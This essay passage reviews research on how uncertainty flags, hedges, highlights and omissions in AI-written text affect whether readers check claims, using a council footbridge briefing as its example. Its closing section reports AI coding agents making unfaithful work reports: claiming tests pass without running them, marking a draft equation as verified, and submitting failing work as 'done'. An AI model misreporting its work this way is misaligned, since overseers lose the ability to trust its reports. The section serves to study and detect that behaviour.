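A guess is more useful when the record is hard to search, because the clerk can use "March 2019" to decide which year's files to open first. Some claims are also hard to describe without stating them. A note that "a finding about the bridge's condition is missing" would help the manager far less than "inspectors may have found corrosion in 2019 (please check)".

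The wording of an announcement matters too. "No inspection on record" reads as a fact about the bridge, while "I could not establish the date" describes only what the model could do. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) ran a related comparison in which non-experts searched breast scans for rare simulated cancers, using a computer aid that missed a third of them. When the aid detected no cancer, it showed nothing in some experiments and a message such as "Cancer Absent" in others. People missed fewer cancers when the aid's message was definite and appeared only as an alert.

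An aid's silence can also affect people's decisions. Patterson and Kunar cite earlier studies in which people missed more cancers when an aid failed to mark them than when they had no aid. Those people could still see the scan, but the manager has nothing to examine when the model leaves something out without saying so.

### "I don't know" from a chatbot

Recent studies of chatbots more often measure how people feel about abstention than what they do after it. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people 18 questions with prepared replies. Depending on the group, none, two or four of the replies were refusals, and the rest were split evenly between true and false answers. People rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones but more satisfying than the refusals.

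A bare refusal scored about 1.2 out of 5 for satisfaction. Giving a reason, either too little or conflicting information, raised this to 1.9 when people saw two refusals. When they saw four, the score with a reason was only 1.4, and the improvement was not statistically significant. A briefing with 28 announced gaps might therefore irritate the manager even if each one came with a reason.

Refusals did not make people rate the chatbot's remaining answers as more accurate. People were right not to in this experiment, because half of those answers were false however often the chatbot refused. If a model abstained when it was likely to be wrong, its remaining answers would deserve more trust, but people may not trust them more unless they can see that the model is right more often. Refusals also did not lower people's overall opinion of the system.

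Interviews with professionals give some idea of what people do after a refusal. *Learning from AVA* (Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues, 2026) studied a research assistant that draws on more than 4,000 World Bank reports. When the reports don't support an answer, it declines to answer, gives a reason and suggests another way to search. Over 2,200 people used it during a five-month trial, and the researchers interviewed 20 of them. Most interviewees welcomed the refusals. Some rephrased their question, and one called a refusal "half of the answer", taking it as a sign of a gap in the research.

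Others saw refusals only as an obstacle. One said that after repeated refusals, "I'm just going to go and use Google". Evaluations of a single model can't detect the risk that people will take unanswered questions elsewhere. If the manager turns to a chatbot that guesses more freely, it may assert the doubtful date without flagging it.

### From diagnoses and images to prose

The clinicians made 62% of their treatment decisions correctly without help, and people judging the wildlife images were right 58% of the time. When the model abstained, they could fall back on their own judgement. But the manager has no independent opinion about when someone last inspected the footbridge, so if the model omits the date, the manager has to look it up or leave it blank. A displayed guess could also influence the manager more, since people followed the model most when they were unsure.

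Jabbour and colleagues also used a far better detector than any council could buy. About 89% of the predictions they withheld were wrong, compared with 43% of the claims that the first detector would remove from the briefing. On diseases where the model was usually right, its predictions raised the share of correct treatment decisions from 76% to between 81% and 83%. A detector that a council could buy would withhold more of these helpful predictions.

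Bondi and colleagues doubt that their specific results would hold for other data, uses or levels of expertise. Agarwal and colleagues' experiment is closer to the manager's task because participants judged written claims and could search for evidence. But participants saw each claim whether or not they saw the model's probability, so the experiment tested the effect of hiding a rating, not a claim. Comparing omission with flags requires an experiment that hides doubtful text from some readers and highlights it for others.

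## Do readers check what is flagged?

Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, ran this comparison with 148 IBM employees. Each participant played a journalist and read four biographies that ChatGPT had written about little-known people. A biography made 34 claims on average, and 43% of them were false. Human annotators had already labelled every claim as true or false, and the researchers treated the false ones as the doubtful text. Five groups saw the biographies in different forms:

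- Plain: "He studied architecture before moving to Paris in 1950."
- Doubtful text highlighted: the same sentence, with the part after "architecture" in orange.
- Reliable text highlighted: the same sentence, with "He studied architecture" in blue.
- Doubtful text removed: "He studied architecture [..]"
- Doubtful text made vague: "He studied architecture before moving to another country in the 1950s."

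After each biography, participants judged whether one claim from the original version was correct. They could open the person's Wikipedia article before answering.

| Presentation | Right judgements | Opened the article | Trust in the AI (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 78% | 58% | 3.22 |
| Doubtful text highlighted | 66% | 37% | 3.23 |
| Reliable text highlighted | 78% | 60% | 3.31 |
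| Doubtful text removed | 86% | 59% | 3.87 |
| Doubtful text made vague | 90% | 56% | 3.87 |

Highlighting doubtful text led to significantly fewer correct judgements than removing it or making it vague. No other difference in correct judgements was statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that highlighting or omission is better or worse than plain text.

The orange highlights also did not appear to make people check more. Participants who saw them opened the Wikipedia article less often than those who read plain text, although this difference could be due to chance. Trust was significantly higher when the doubtful text was removed or made vague, which was reasonable because those versions contained no false claims.

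### Labels that are never wrong

Removal did well partly because it deleted only falsehoods, so readers of a shortened biography could have judged every claim correctly by accepting what the text said and rejecting anything it didn't. Readers of a highlighted biography could have done equally well by rejecting everything in orange, yet a third of their judgements were wrong.

One possible reason is that participants took orange to mean doubtful, when every orange passage was false. Another is anchoring, as in the wildlife experiment, since these participants had read the false claims. Do and Geyer didn't test either explanation.

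No real detector labels claims this well. The council's first detector marks 60% of false claims and 20% of true ones. In a typical biography, with about 15 false claims and 19 true ones, deleting the marked claims would remove nine false ones and four true ones. Six of the remaining 21 would still be false. If half the test claims were true, a reader who accepted only the claims left in the text would judge 70% of the test claims correctly, compared with all of them if the detector were perfect. A reader who saw the marked claims highlighted instead, and rejected them, would also be right 70% of the time, but could look them up and recover the four true ones in the biography.

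Readers might not notice such losses. Participants rated the shortened biographies 3.07 out of 5 for completeness, against 3.45 for plain text, and the difference was not significant. Do and Geyer suggest that this is because the participants knew almost nothing about the subjects. Their average familiarity rating was 1.05 out of 5. A manager who has never heard of the Mill Lane footbridge might miss omissions for the same reason.

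The vague version had the highest score, but it took the most work. A language model drafted the vaguer wording, and the researchers reviewed and corrected it by hand. They warn that some readers, such as medical researchers, may need the precision that this method removes.

Do and Geyer looked for ways to build trust in an AI system that helps people work efficiently. They say their findings don't apply to high-stakes decisions where human oversight is essential. Their results are more relevant to someone reading about a minor historical figure than to a manager deciding whether to approve bridge repairs.

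### Doubt by answer, by step or by word

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) directly recorded whether marks lead people to look things up. The researchers gave 192 Americans, none with a medical job, eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, each with an answer from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could follow links in the answer or use a search panel beside it.

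One group saw no sign of doubt, and the other three saw it in different forms:

- Whole answer: a bar showing one uncertainty score, which the model had reported itself.
- Reasoning step: a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with a score based on the model's own report.
- Word: red shading on the words to which the model had given a low probability. Readers could adjust how much shading they saw.

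| Where the doubt appeared | Agreed with the model | Right answers | Confidence in own answer (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 67.4% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Reasoning step | 66.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Word | 73.0% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

None of the marks significantly changed the share of right answers. Word-level marks made people agree with the model more often, the opposite of what a warning should do. Agreement rose from 82.7% to 88.6% when the model was right and from 51.7% to 57.3% when it was wrong. Because the model was right half the time, the added right answers and added wrong answers nearly cancelled out.

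Villavicencio and colleagues think the shading reassured people about the unshaded parts of an answer. The shading was also a poor guide to errors, since scores based on word probabilities were among the weakest in tests of detectors.

The main effect of step-level marks was that people checked less. They clicked a link on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% without marks, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. One participant didn't check because the tool seemed to summarise "all key information". The researchers suggest that people used the diagram instead of outside sources.

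People with step-level marks searched the web on 34% of the questions the model got wrong and 16% of those it got right. People without marks showed no significant difference between the two. The step-level group made fewer checks but concentrated them more on the model's errors, and its accuracy was about the same. That could help a manager who can make only 30 checks, as long as the scores deserve the reliance people place on them. Here the scores came from a model that was often overconfident when wrong.

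The experiment can't show whether the position of the marks caused these differences, because the three kinds also differed in how they looked and how the program estimated the doubt. The step-level group saw an organised diagram of arguments, which might have reduced checking even without scores. The researchers accepted this limitation because each level of detail normally comes with its own method and display.

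The questions also limited what checking could achieve, because the researchers had chosen ones that a layperson couldn't easily answer with a search engine. One participant reported searching the web carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half the questions right. An inspection date in the council's records is much easier to check.

### Hedges in words

Villavicencio and colleagues adapted their method from an earlier experiment with 404 people, in which expressed doubt had a better result. The earlier experiment also used eight yes-or-no medical questions and AI answers that were right half the time. For two of the groups, half of the answers began with a hedge. One group read first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and the other read impersonal ones, such as "It's unclear, but it seems".

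People who saw no hedges agreed with the AI on 80.9% of questions and answered 63.9% correctly. With first-person hedges, agreement fell to 74.8% and accuracy rose to 72.8%, both significant changes. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that were not significant. A group without AI answered 74.2% correctly, so the first-person hedges mostly undid the harm caused by the AI's answers.

The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. The hedges helped because they made people more cautious about a system that was wrong half the time. In the first-person group, a hedge raised people's accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI was wrong and lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2% when the AI was right. At those rates, random hedges help only if more than about 26% of the AI's answers are wrong. In the bridge briefing, where 20% of the claims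 are false, they would slightly lower accuracy.

By the same reasoning, the word-level marks would have looked better with a more accurate model. If the model had been right 80% of the time and people had responded the same way, their extra agreement with it would have raised their accuracy by three to four points. But they would have gained this by accepting more of what the model wrote, without getting better at finding its errors. People benefit from distrusting the model in experiments where half the answers are wrong, so the results may not carry over to a more accurate model.

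The groups with and without hedges did not differ significantly in how often they used links or searched the web. Within the first-person group, however, people reported doing their own search for 34.1% of the hedged answers and 23.0% of the unhedged answers. This is modest evidence that a hedge can prompt readers to check the answer it is attached to.

### Programmers with marked code

The strongest evidence that people act on marks comes from programmers. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), 30 employees of a large technology company corrected errors in each of three short programs that an AI tool had written. Participants had ten minutes per program and could run tests at any time.

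Every participant worked once without highlights, once with highlights on the code to which the AI had given the lowest probability, and once with highlights on the code that people were most likely to edit. To find the code people were likely to edit, the researchers had asked nine other programmers to correct the same programs. The researchers then highlighted each piece that at least four of the six people who worked on that program had changed. The two kinds of highlight covered almost the same amount of text (205 and 203 characters).

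When highlights were based on likely edits, programmers edited about 65% of the highlighted pieces of code, compared with 47% of the same pieces without highlights. For highlights based on probability, the figures were 26% and 23%. The probability-based highlights often fell on correct code, such as the name of a new variable, because the AI could have chosen many other names.

Programmers finished in 8.6 minutes on average with highlights on likely edits, 9.3 minutes with no highlights and 9.6 minutes with highlights on improbable code. The difference between highlighting likely edits and highlighting nothing was not significant. Their code passed 50% of the tests with highlights on likely edits, 38% with no highlights and 30% with highlights on improbable code, but with only 30 people, these differences were not significant either.

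Marks seem to have worked better on code in Vasconcelos and colleagues' study than on biographies in Do and Geyer's, although both studies used labels that came from people. This may be because a programmer has to make the code work and can test a change within seconds, while Do and Geyer's participants only had to give an opinion on one claim. The manager's task is somewhere in between, since the manager has to decide whether to approve the briefing, but checking the council's records takes longer than running a test.

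The programmers are also closer to professional reviewers than the laypeople who answered medical questions, since finding faults in code is part of their job. Across all three versions of the tool, programmers with more than five years of experience in the programming language passed 51.5% of the tests, while those with less than a year passed 8.3%. The less experienced programmers also had more trouble deciding what to do about a highlight.

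These marks were close to the best possible, because they came from people who had already corrected the same code. A general tool would have to predict edits to code that nobody has corrected yet. It would also learn only from errors that programmers notice, so it would miss those that most people overlook.

### What people prefer

Much of the support for marks comes from asking people which design they like. *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 104 IBM employees each. Participants saw an AI answer beside a source text they were told to treat as accurate. They rated versions of the answer marked in six different ways to show how well each part matched the source.

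The favourite design coloured every phrase on a scale from red for false to green for true. It raised trust from 2.63 to 3.31 out of 7 in the first experiment and from 2.75 to 3.67 in the second. In the first experiment, participants also rated the answer easier to check with the colours (4.74) than as plain text (4.29). In the second, this difference was smaller and not significant.

The researchers didn't ask participants to find the errors, so the ratings don't show whether colour helped anyone find them. Everyone also saw the plain version first, so they had already read the answer before rating any of the marked versions. That could have made the marked versions seem easier to check.

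The ratings did suggest that colour brought trust closer to what the answer deserved. The first experiment in *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (Do, Dugan and colleagues, 2024) used an answer that was about half wrong and described the comedy *Austin Powers in Goldmember* as a documentary. The 17 people who had rated the plain answer as fairly accurate trusted the AI less once they saw the colours. The other 87 trusted it more, apparently because the colours confirmed errors they had already noticed. The researchers made this comparison after the experiment and did not test it statistically.

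Readers may not like the marks that help them. First-person hedges improved people's answers but made them less willing to use the AI again. They rated their willingness at 2.91 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.25 for people who saw no hedges. A company that chose its design by popularity would probably reject the hedges and keep the colours, even though only the hedges had been shown to improve accuracy.

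### What an unmarked claim suggests

Flagging some claims can make the rest seem more accurate. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) found this with news headlines when only some of the false ones carried warnings. Readers appear to assume that someone checked the unmarked headlines too and found nothing wrong. Fact-checkers can't keep up with everything people publish, so many false headlines have no warning.

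The paper's two online experiments involved 6,739 Americans, according to Engineers Ireland's *The catch to putting warning labels on fake news*. *Warnings may help flag fake news, but they also backfire*, from Science News Explores, describes an early version in which 5,271 people rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. The problem disappeared when the researchers also tagged true stories "Verified", because a missing tag no longer suggested that a story had passed a check.

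Some of the programmers made the same inference about code. One told Vasconcelos and colleagues, "I'll just assume it thinks it's fine if it's not highlighted." But highlights seem to have drawn attention to the marked code without reducing edits elsewhere. With highlights on likely edits, programmers left 87% of the unhighlighted code unchanged, and a rough calculation from the published rates suggests that people without highlights also left about 87% of that code unchanged.

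The experiment with hedges suggests the opposite of the one with headlines. When the AI was wrong and didn't hedge, people in the first-person group answered correctly 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% for people who never saw a hedge. Seeing doubt in some answers may have made the first-person group more careful with all answers. The evidence is only suggestive, because the two figures come from separate statistical models and the researchers didn't test the difference. Readers may also take a hedge as a sign that the system can be wrong, but a fact-checker's warning as a sign that somebody has been checking.

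Highlights can't mark something that is missing. One of the three programs added an extra "0" to its output and also failed to handle a special case. The better highlights marked the "0", and deleting it was enough to pass the tests. Three of the nine people with those highlights submitted code that still failed in the special case, as did three of ten with the other highlights and two of eleven with none. The highlights didn't clearly make this mistake more common, but people who made it with the better highlights submitted their code sooner, after an average of 6.8 minutes, compared with 7.5 for those with no highlights.

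Accurate marks on true claims don't always help readers. Do and Geyer's blue highlights covered only true claims, but people who saw them judged 78% of the test claims correctly, the same as people who read plain text.

### False alarms and attention

People who hear too many false alarms start to ignore them, a problem that hospitals call alarm fatigue. The highlights based on probability often marked correct code. One programmer remembered seeing one on every two or three lines, decided that they were noise and "completely ignored" them. Another said they seemed less useful because they were on things the AI had got right. Some participants in Villavicencio and colleagues' study also described the red words as visual noise, though others said the shading showed them where to look.

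The number of marks seems to matter as well as their accuracy. In the first experiment by Do and colleagues, three designs marked individual words, with ten marks each, and people rated two of them easier to check than plain text. In the second, the answers had 17 or 39 marks, and two of the three designs scored lower than plain text. The worst, which printed a number beside each word, scored 3.57 out of 7, against 4.81 for plain text. The second experiment also used different questions and had a smaller share of inaccurate words, so the number of marks may not be the only reason for the lower scores.

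Programmers similarly wanted the AI to withhold a suggestion when it was very unsure, because a heavily marked one would be too much work to repair. This also favours omission, at least when most of a text is doubtful and the reader can easily write a replacement.

False alarms become more common as models improve, unless detectors improve too. With 20 errors in the briefing, the council's first detector marks 28 claims, 12 of them false. Suppose a better model makes only two errors in 100 claims, and the detector still marks 60% of false claims and 20% of true ones. The detector would mark about 21 claims, and on average only about one would be false. A manager who checked them all would confirm about 16 correct claims for each error found, and might well stop checking after a few such briefings.

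The detector would have to mark only about 1% of the true claims, while still catching 60% of the false ones, for half its flags on that better briefing to be right. The council could instead raise the threshold to mark fewer claims, but the detector would then miss more of the remaining errors.

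## What should a flag contain, and who should resolve it?

A false alarm matters less if the reader can dismiss it in seconds. "Please check this date" identifies the claim but gives the manager nowhere to start. A fuller flag on the footbridge sentence could read:

> The model wrote **March 2019** from memory, without consulting a source. When it was asked the same question five times, two of its answers gave May 2018. The date can be checked in the bridge inspection log, under Mill Lane.

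This flag marks only the date, so a clerk doesn't also recheck the opening year. The reason for doubt includes a second date to look for. The flag also shows that nobody has looked the date up, and it names a record that should show the correct one. The model may be wrong about that record too, so a program should fill in as much of the flag as it can, for example by logging which documents the model opened.

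### Passages or explanations?

At CSIRO, Australia's national research agency, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested what kind of supporting material helps people check AI answers. They asked 162 members of the public to judge 15 answers to questions about three popular-science articles, such as where a study took place or what it found. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer in a keyword search, and a third saw an AI-written explanation.

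| Supporting material | Time per answer | Right judgements | AI answers accepted | Wrong answers caught (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | 71.5% | 74% |
| Three passages | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | 64.7% | 81% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | 86.5% | 40% |

The last column is calculated from the published averages, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. The groups did not differ significantly in how many answers they judged correctly, but people with explanations caught significantly fewer wrong answers than either other group. Their overall accuracy was still similar because they accepted nearly all the right answers, which were the majority.

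The explanations may have done more harm than necessary because the researchers prompted the AI to justify every answer, including the wrong ones. Explanations that argued both for and against each answer might mislead people less. Participants didn't trust the explanations more than the passages or the full article, but with explanations they put more trust in the AI that had produced the answers, rating it 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.3 with passages and 4.1 with the full article.

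Passages saved more than a quarter of the time with little loss of accuracy. They worked less well for answers that drew on several parts of an article. The full text seemed to help most with those answers, although its advantage over passages was not statistically significant. A flag on the inspection date could therefore show one line from the log, while a flag on "the bridge is in poor condition" should link to the whole report. The experiment measured how well people check answers but not how often they do so, because the researchers excluded people who mostly ignored the supporting material.

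### Quotations that a program can compare

Many chatbots already link to sources, but finding the supporting sentence in a linked source takes effort. In *Designing AI factual claims for “easy verification”*, an online post, Raemon suspects that people rarely do it and proposes that the AI find a primary source, quote it exactly and name its author. The reader could expand the quotation into the full document, with the passage highlighted. A cheap model would check that the quotation matched the source, and the AI would label its own inferences as inferences.

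A commenter objected that this works only if somebody has already written the fact down in a suitable form, and not if the user wants an explanation or a summary. Raemon agreed that people mostly want explanations and summaries from language models. For those, the AI could write from the retrieved sources and check its text against them. Copyright is another obstacle. Commenters reported that Claude's instructions on its website limited quotations to 15 words, which may be too few to show what a passage means.

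Raemon gives an argument but no experiment. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a similar design in *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*. They gave 26 creative professionals an AI tool that drew on 162 documents about climate storytelling. A program underlined each quotation in green, yellow or red, depending on how closely it matched the source. Clicking a quotation opened the document at that passage.

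The program marked 84 of 1,340 quotations yellow or red. The researchers checked all 84 and found that 79 were wrong: the AI had fabricated 37, attributed 36 to the wrong source and paraphrased six. The program's precision was therefore 94%, compared with 43% for the council's first detector. Comparing a quotation with a document is much easier than estimating whether a claim is true. The researchers didn't check the green quotations, so nobody knows how many errors the program missed.

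The colours also directed attention. Among the 18 people who hovered over both kinds of underline, yellow or red underlines received an average of 3.2 hovers each, and green ones 0.9. Participants opened source documents 2.6 times on average, compared with 1.8 in a version without underlines. This difference could be due to chance, but visits shorter than 30 seconds rose significantly, from 0.35 to 1.31.

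A green underline shows only that the words appear in the document. The document may still be wrong or out of date, and one participant complained of outdated sources.

### Errors that the model doesn't doubt

Flagging claims that lack a supporting source can catch errors even when the model's confidence is high. For example, if the model gives a date as March 2019 but the log has May 2018, a program that searches the log for March 2019 will find no support for it.

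The disadvantage is the number of flags, which would be 100 for a briefing written from memory. Suppose instead that a program searches the council's records and finds support for 60 of the 80 true claims and none of the 20 false ones. It flags the other 40, half of which are false. The manager has time for only 30 checks, and checking a random 30 would find about 15 errors.

Doubt can help the manager choose which claims to check. If the council's first detector is as accurate on these 40 claims as on the whole briefing, it marks 16 of them, 12 false and four true. The manager checks those 16, then uses the other 14 checks on the remaining 24 claims, which contain eight errors. On average, this finds 16.7 errors and leaves 3.3. Checking only the 28 claims that the detector marks in the full briefing would leave eight. Magazine fact-checkers use a writer's worries in much the same way.

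The calculation assumes that the program never finds support for a false claim. But it might, if the log contains a mistake or the program matches the date to the wrong bridge.

### Can the model resolve its own doubts?

Before passing a flag to a person, the model could question itself. Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, trained small models to do this with a method called VeriFY. Asked when the footbridge last had a full inspection, a trained model would work roughly like this:

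1. It gives a first answer, March 2019.
2. It writes a question that tests the answer from another angle, such as "Which bridge had a full inspection in March 2019?"
3. It answers the test question.
4. It answers the original question again, taking the test question and its answer into account.
5. It compares its two answers to the original question. If they agree, it gives the answer. If they don't, it declines.

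The training examples use the model's own answers, and a larger model writes the test questions and compares the results. The model answers each test question without seeing its first answer. The researchers keep only examples in which a correct first answer passed the comparison or a wrong one failed it.

Some training examples have to contain false answers, which the model might learn to repeat. The training therefore shows the model those answers but doesn't reward it for reproducing them. One version withholds the reward only for the false answers, and another withholds it for everything up to the last false answer.

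The paper reports that VeriFY reduced hallucinations by 9.7% to 53.3% and recall by 0.4% to 5.7%. Recall here means the share of questions a model still answers, out of those it knows. Both effects were larger on trivia questions, where the two versions that skipped false answers cut wrong answers by 32% to 76% but declined about 6% to 15% of the questions the model seemed to know. For Google's Gemma 2 9B, wrong answers fell from 22.0% to 10.0% of all questions, and right answers fell from 77.0% to 74.7%. Ordinary training on refusals lowered Gemma's wrong answers more, to 6.9%, but also lowered its right answers to 64.3%.

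A model can pass its own test with a false date by giving the same date twice. When the trained Gemma model answered questions from HotpotQA, which each combine several facts, 44% of its answers were still wrong. VeriFY also has the model decline to answer in cases where it could flag the conflict. If the model's first answer is March 2019 and the test question leads to May 2018, it could print March 2019 with a note about the conflict, and the clerk would have two dates to look for.

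Searching brings in evidence from outside the model. Guo and colleagues trained models to state a confidence or write an "uncertain" marker, and used both signals to decide when to search. A model first answered from memory. The signal could then trigger a single search, after which the model answered again. The table shows results on 2,500 factual questions, counting only answers that matched the reference exactly.

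| Model and search rule | Questions searched | Exact answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, never searches | 0% | 25.9% |
| Original model, always searches | 100% | 28.4% |
| Original model, prompted to write markers | 3.5% | 20.5% |
| Trained to write markers | 61.4% | 40.9% |
| Trained to state confidence | 48.1% | 41.6% |

Always searching hardly helped overall, and on trivia questions it lowered the score from 54.8% to 43.0%, probably because unhelpful search results replaced answers the model would have gotten right without them. Training improved the answers a little even without a search, but most of the gain seems to come from searching at the right times. In a separate test of the marker, however, about 28% of the answers that triggered no search were wrong, so a search that depends on doubt misses confident errors, just as a flag based on doubt does.

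### A second model or a person

A second model can check the first, but it may have learned the same false date from the same web page. It helps most when it uses evidence that the first model didn't. Even then it makes mistakes, as Obeso and colleagues' web-searching labeller did, so a council that let it delete claims automatically would lose some true ones.

A person is still needed when records contradict each other, exist only on paper, or leave out something an engineer remembers. Someone also has to decide whether an unresolved claim is safe to use, and answer for that decision. Raemon wants a human to be responsible for AI claims, and the council could partly achieve this by recording the name of the clerk who resolved each flag.

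The results from Irons and colleagues suggest having a program compare quotations and dates with the records, and a second model find the passages that bear on the other claims. The clerk should see these passages before the model's verdict, or perhaps without the verdict, because a confident explanation could lead the clerk to accept an error.

### What happens when another model rewrites the text

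The manager may ask another model to shorten the briefing for the mayor. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such rewriting preserves doubt. One radiology report listed a lung disease as a possible explanation for something on an X-ray. The model Qwen3 8B paraphrased the sentence to say that the disease was the explanation.

The researchers had five models paraphrase single sentences, and GPT-5.4 mini judged whether each new version sounded more or less certain than the original. Certainty changed in 38% to 64% of scientific findings and 24% to 38% of sentences from radiology reports. When the models rewrote the findings as news, it changed in up to 75% of them. Most models raised certainty 1.5 to two times as often as they lowered it. Human raters agreed only weakly with one another about which sentence sounded more certain, so the exact percentages depend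 on the judge.

Repeated rewriting made the problem worse in medical text. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Larger models also changed certainty, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 56% of the findings it rewrote as news. Adding three instructions, including one to preserve certainty, reduced the average share of paraphrases that changed the certainty of scientific findings from 51% to 40%. The remaining changes raised and lowered certainty about equally often.

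Results were better for whole documents. Among claims the researchers could match between the two versions, the level of certainty changed for 15% to 25% in summaries of academic abstracts and only 2% to 5% in rewritten radiology reports.

Rewriting can also remove a hedge altogether. In *Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026), a short news article passed through a chain of 100 copies of Gemini 3 Flash, each told to share the important parts. The researchers repeated this 100 times and tracked 26 details, of which about nine survived on average. The town's name always survived, but hedges were among the first details to go, with a half-life of one step. The article contained only two hedges, and an instruction to share the important parts encourages a model to drop qualifications. Few real texts pass through 100 models, but with a half-life that short, a single summary could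 remove a flag.

In another experiment, they started with ten texts that ranged from very tentative to extremely assertive. After 100 steps, the models had strengthened the tentative texts and toned down the assertive ones, leaving all ten close to the same moderate level of certainty. A flagged claim and a checked one could therefore end up sounding alike.

A model can even weaken a claim that someone has confirmed. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of documents that presented a claim as the conclusion of a large study, and asked 22 model versions to summarise them. The documents in each pair were identical except that one claim agreed with what models tend to believe and the other contradicted it. All 22 were less faithful to the claims that contradicted what models tend to believe, by 4 to 32 percentage points.

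Some summaries changed "confirmed" to "claims", and others added words such as "debunked". Some stated the opposite of the source with no sign of the change. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap and summarised only 67% of the contradictory documents faithfully. Asking models to reason first often widened the gap, from 26 to 41 points for Llama 3.1 70B.

Many of the contradictory claims were false or harmful, so readers might sometimes benefit from the change, though they wouldn't learn what the source had claimed. The same behavior could undo a clerk's correction. If the clerk replaces March 2019 with May 2018 but the next model is highly confident in the March date, it might write that the inspection "reportedly" took place in May. This is less likely for an obscure footbridge than for a famous one, because the models mostly kept to the source on subjects where they weren't highly confident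 in an answer.

A flag should therefore not exist only in the wording of a sentence. The council could also store each claim in a table with its source, its status and the name of the clerk who checked it. A program could then compare every new version of the briefing with the table and restore any missing flags.

Systems in which several models share a task need something similar. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, describe how an uncertain choice can look reliable once a model passes it on as a tidy search query or a completed form. Later steps may then treat a tentative judgement as a firm premise, according to *LProp* (2026). In tests by Shi and colleagues, passing on a signal of uncertainty made the receiving model less overconfident.

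Shi and colleagues consider a single confidence score too crude, because it doesn't show why a choice is doubtful or what to do about it. They propose passing on part of the first model's internal activations. In an experiment with a small model, the activations indicated its uncertainty better than its answer, a score or a written description did. But people can't read activations, so a clerk would still need a written note.

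### When an agent reports on its own work

AI agents run commands and edit files to carry out tasks, then report what they did. An agent may report that "all tests pass" without having run any, though someone can check that claim. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) calls such false or unsupported claims unfaithful reporting. These claims can spread because an agent that resumes the work in a new session relies on earlier records and may build on a step that nobody completed.

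The paper starts from cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted it was inaccurate or unsupported. These cases show that the problem occurs in real use, but not how common it is, because they leave out false claims that nobody questioned. Forkast, a news site, describes an example from OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 Sol. The model edited a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified, and OpenAI listed this as a claim of work not done.

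In a pilot for *Truthgate* (2026), a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, never concealed a failure in 36 attempts at programming tasks whose tests could not all pass. This suggests a true concealment rate below about 8% in that setting. The wording of the instructions still made a difference. When the researchers forbade the model to edit the tests and told it to say so if they could not all pass, it reported the failure in all 12 attempts. Without the request to say so, it submitted the work as "done" in four of 12 attempts. It admitted the failure in its report each time, but a manager who looked only at the status would have been misled. The pilot used small tasks and a single model, so other agents may behave differently.

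Checking an agent's report doesn't require an estimate of the agent's confidence, because the computer can record every command and its result. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a procedure that starts by collecting the agent's claims about what it did, what works and what it verified. The procedure then looks for claims of work that the record shows did not happen, and for summaries that report success but omit errors. In the *Truthgate* pilot, a separate program reran the original tests on the finished code and logged every change to the files, so the researchers didn't have to rely on the agent's account.

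Developers may have had little incentive to improve these reports. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) finds that most tests of agents' abilities measure whether the task succeeds, not whether the agent warns the user when it is likely to fail. An agent that reports "I changed the date format but did not run the tests" would gain nothing on such a test.

The council would face the same problem if it asked an agent to resolve the briefing's 28 flags. The agent might open the records for only 20 claims and report that it had verified all 28. The manager should receive the passage that supports each claim and a search log that the agent cannot edit. A program could then remove the flag from any claim whose passage matched the records, and leave the other flags for a clerk.
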